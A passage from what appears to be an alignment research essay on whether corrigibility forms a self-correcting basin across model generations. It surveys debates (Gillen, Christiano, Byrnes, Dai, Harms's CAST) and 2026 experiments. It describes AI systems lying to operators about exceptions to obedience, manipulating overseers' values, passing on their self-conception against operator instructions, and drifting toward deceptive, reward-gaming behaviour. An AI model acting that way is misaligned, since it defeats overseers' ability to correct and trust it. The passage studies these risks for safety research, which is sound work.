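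The toy model can represent this by splitting the error in two. Suppose each round adds 0.04 of visible error and 0.01 of hidden error, and only the visible error carried over from earlier rounds shrinks, with a = 0.8. The visible error levels off at 0.2, but the hidden error keeps growing, and the total reaches the threshold of 0.5 after about 30 rounds. Developers who could measure only the visible error would have seen a stable system for most of that time.

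In the comments on Gillen's essay, one reader asked why a system couldn't start to notice a problem and report it before the problem takes hold. Gillen accepted that this could happen but thought many of the changes would be too abrupt. For example, people who realise that a habit works against them usually stop endorsing it at once. The reader replied that they often take a long time to stop the habit itself, and that people who lose their religion tend to do so in stages. Gillen agreed that religion was a decent analogy, in which the developers are like a pastor who tries to catch doubts early, and that this sometimes works.

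Another reader suggested that a system uncertain about what people want would keep treating their corrections as evidence, and so would keep improving. Gillen replied that such a system stops being correctable after enough updates, because once it is confident that it knows what people want, it has no reason to defer to someone who disagrees. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The reader thought a good reasoner would still reconsider if it saw something it had thought almost impossible, such as visibly frightened people trying to shut it down. That is true if the system interprets people's behaviour correctly, but a system with a faulty method of interpretation may explain the fear away.

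Gillen considers the iterative approach "near guaranteed to fail". He bases this on imagining faults that would pass every test and judging how likely each one is, which he acknowledges is hard to do without bias. His examples are a good reason not to assume that a is below 1 for hidden errors. But they don't justify his near-certainty, because they don't show how often training produces such errors.

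### Drift in the wish to stay correctable

Steven Byrnes has raised a related worry about the desire for correction itself. Another commenter had compared the basin to a space probe that people can reprogram only by radio. If the probe accepts an awkward programming language, engineers can use it to install a better one. Similarly, if an AI system obeys only polite instructions, its owner can politely ask it to obey all instructions. But if the engineers accidentally upload software that doesn't work, the probe ignores every later signal.

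Byrnes agreed that this would repair most faults but thought that, given enough time, a system would develop a fault that it didn't want repaired. In his example, a system comes to care about its operator's close friends. If the operator later turns against them and tells the system to obey without exception, it still makes an exception for the friends and lies about it.

The other commenter replied that such a system is already outside the basin, and that AI systems don't develop faults spontaneously. The first point is correct, but the question was whether a system inside the basin would stay there. Byrnes answered the second by pointing out that training improves whatever it measures, and nobody has a formula for corrigibility. Training for something else can therefore reduce corrigibility, much as harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals.

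He also observed that a system cannot know what it will think next week. To stay correctable, it would have to guard against insights it hasn't had yet, including ones that change its understanding of what correction means. He raised the possibility of giving a separate part of the system a veto over changes and preventing that part from learning more about human psychology, but he was unsure whether this would work.

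### The overseer's values

Self-correction brings a system closer to what its overseer wants, which is a problem if the system can influence what the overseer wants. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, describes a valet who brings photograph albums to an ageing billionaire deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The valet can influence the will by choosing which photographs go on top. Suppose the billionaire instead wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes a charity good. Almost any way of educating him will shape what he ends up valuing. Armstrong concludes that the valet can't avoid manipulating the billionaire without first working out what he truly values, and that a valet who has worked that out hardly needs corrigibility.

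Christiano answered in the comments that a user can ask the AI system what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it says it is trying to make the user believe something, the user can tell it to stop. If it lies, it has to keep its other answers consistent with the lie, which is a much more blatant failure and easier to detect. This test works for concealed aims, but Wei Dai, who has written widely on the philosophical side of AI safety, described a system that would pass it. The system is open about wanting to discuss a moral question, but it gives some kinds of argument too much weight and explains them very persuasively. The user could ask many questions, get honest answers, and still end up convinced of something wrong.

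Dai also asked whose wishes define the basin. If the system answers to the user as he was at the start, nothing pulls it back after it has changed his mind. If it answers to the user as he is now, the basin becomes "a moving target which can be pushed around by the AI". Christiano chose the current user and accepted that the target moves. He wants the system to influence people's values only in ways they would want, and he regards mistakes in moral reasoning as a separate and less urgent problem. Dai still worried that small errors of this kind could compound. In the toy model, the error is measured from the overseer's current values, so it could stay at 0.25 while those values move further from their starting point every round.

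Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, extends the argument to the overseer's initial values. A person may be wrong about what they value, perhaps because they follow a mistaken ideology or prefer advisers who flatter them. That person and a corrigible AI system then form an agent with distorted values, which will end up with the right values only if human values have a basin of attraction of their own. If so, systems that try to learn human values directly could benefit from it too, and corrigibility would lose part of its advantage.

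One commenter guessed that such a basin exists for people who are careful enough, and that it is "very thin along some dimensions, but very thick along some other dimensions". Dai asked how likely humanity was to be careful enough when almost nobody was studying the question. His objection concerns how much good a system would do if its intention to help survived perfectly but the people it helped were mistaken, so it doesn't count against the claim that trying to help could survive many rounds of training.

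### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made the most developed proposal that relies on the basin, called Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) defines it as designing a model whose overriding objective is to empower particular people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it. The model would accept shutdown, explain its possible flaws, and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible.

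Harms gives two reasons for choosing this goal. He considers it far simpler than human values, so training is more likely to come close to it. Unlike most goals, it also gives a system no reason to protect itself from change. A system whose goal is 60 per cent paperclips and 40 per cent staples will resist losing the staples part, but a system that is mostly corrigible will usually let people make it more corrigible. Combining corrigibility with other goals would weaken this effect, because a system that also aims to be ethical might resist correction if its idea of ethics is mistaken. For the same reason, Harms objects to Christiano's version, in which a system is corrigible only because people prefer it to be.

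A system with no other goal would also have no ethics of its own. Harms accepts that it would help to build a biological weapon after checking that its principal understood the consequences. He calls the plan to build such a system extremely dangerous and would rather nobody built a superintelligence yet, but he thinks other goals are worse.

He has since retracted or weakened several parts of the case, partly because of conversations with Gillen:

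- His mathematical definition of empowerment would reward catastrophe. It subtracted a baseline representing how well things go when people's actions serve values other than the ones used to judge the result. A system could raise its score by making that baseline terrible, and in ordinary life the effect would be to ruin the world.
- The picture of a basin hides how brittle the process may be. Two systems can be nearly equally corrigible but have completely different weights, and a small change to a system's weights can make a large difference to its corrigibility. The last step to full corrigibility might require an entirely new architecture.
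- Without a better theory of how minds work, he now expects the process of finding and fixing flaws to stop yielding results long before a system is reliably corrigible.

Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best available target. His second concession matters most for compression, because it means that a change to the weights that looks small to an engineer could alter corrigibility enough to take a system across the threshold. He also takes seriously the objection that learning to be competent teaches a system to protect itself. This could push the system away from corrigibility even while corrigibility pulls it back, and he doesn't know which effect is stronger.

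Potham and Harms call the basin a hypothesis. They propose training models with 7 billion to over 70 billion weights to be corrigible and testing whether the disposition survives further training, but they report no results. They leave for later work the question of whether it persists when a system modifies itself. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility.

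### Experiments on successors

The question already matters in practice because, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), leading AI models now help develop their successors. Yet no published experiment appears to measure whether a partly corrigible model makes its successor more corrigible, let alone over several generations.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It gave models influence over a successor and examined whether they would pass on their own self-conception. In one scenario, the successor's goal was fixed and the model chose only how much of the training data would express each self-conception. Of the answers that increased the share for one self-conception, 74 to 99 per cent favoured the model's own. When a successor could continue what the model took itself to be, the model made it do so about half the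 time, against the operator's instructions.

Christiano expects this of ordinary agents, which prefer successors like themselves. It also suggests that the exception he describes for corrigible agents doesn't automatically apply to models. But a model's idea of what it is differs from its disposition to help, and it could pass on that idea without harming the disposition.

Repeated self-improvement has led to decline in some studies and stability in others, depending on what guided the changes. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) let AI agents adapt their strategies to the rewards they received. Agents that began aligned soon moved towards unaligned behaviour when breaking the rules was well rewarded, and this behaviour could spread as agents imitated one another. These agents were learning from rewards rather than trying to improve a successor, so the result concerns the pressure that self-correction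 would have to overcome.

*SAHOO* (2026) reports that systems improved over repeated cycles on three types of task without losing alignment. It used an index of goal drift and constraints that the system had to keep satisfying. Because researchers supplied these safeguards, the stability is not evidence that a system would correct itself. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), models in simulated populations inherited values that could mutate, and tests selected which models continued. Most of the simulated strategies ended with deceptive models that scored well but had low true value. Better evaluators combined with tests that changed over time prevented this, so the correction again came from outside the models.

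AI systems can be good at correcting other models when someone has already identified the fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems devised further training to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, that public tests can measure. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the AI systems closed 85 per cent of the safety gap and the humans closed 20 per cent. The AI systems' methods also worked on tests the systems had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used to develop the methods.

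These results make it plausible that a is below 1 for visible errors. They fit Gillen's view as well as Christiano's, because Gillen also expects correction to succeed where people can measure the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a chain in which each agent helps people align the next. It argues that even honest agents could produce convincing research with errors that neither they nor the humans notice, leaving both confident in a misaligned successor.

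Making models better at reporting on themselves might help find more of the hidden errors. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains one model in two roles, an assistant and an observer that predicts the assistant's behaviour and answers questions about its hidden traits. But the two roles share weights, so training the observer also changes the assistant. A method that lowers *a* could therefore add to *d*.

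Researchers could estimate both numbers directly by damaging copies of a corrigible model by different amounts, letting each copy help train a successor, and comparing the errors before and after. If copies with errors of 0.1 and 0.3 produced successors with errors of 0.13 and 0.29, then a would be 0.16/0.2, or 0.8, and d would be 0.05. Training control successors in the same way, but without the damaged model's help, would show how much of the correction came from the model rather than its trainers. Repeating the experiment with greater damage would show where correction stops. The estimate would still cover only errors that the researchers' tests could detect, so they would also need to plant some faults that the model and its trainers did not know about.
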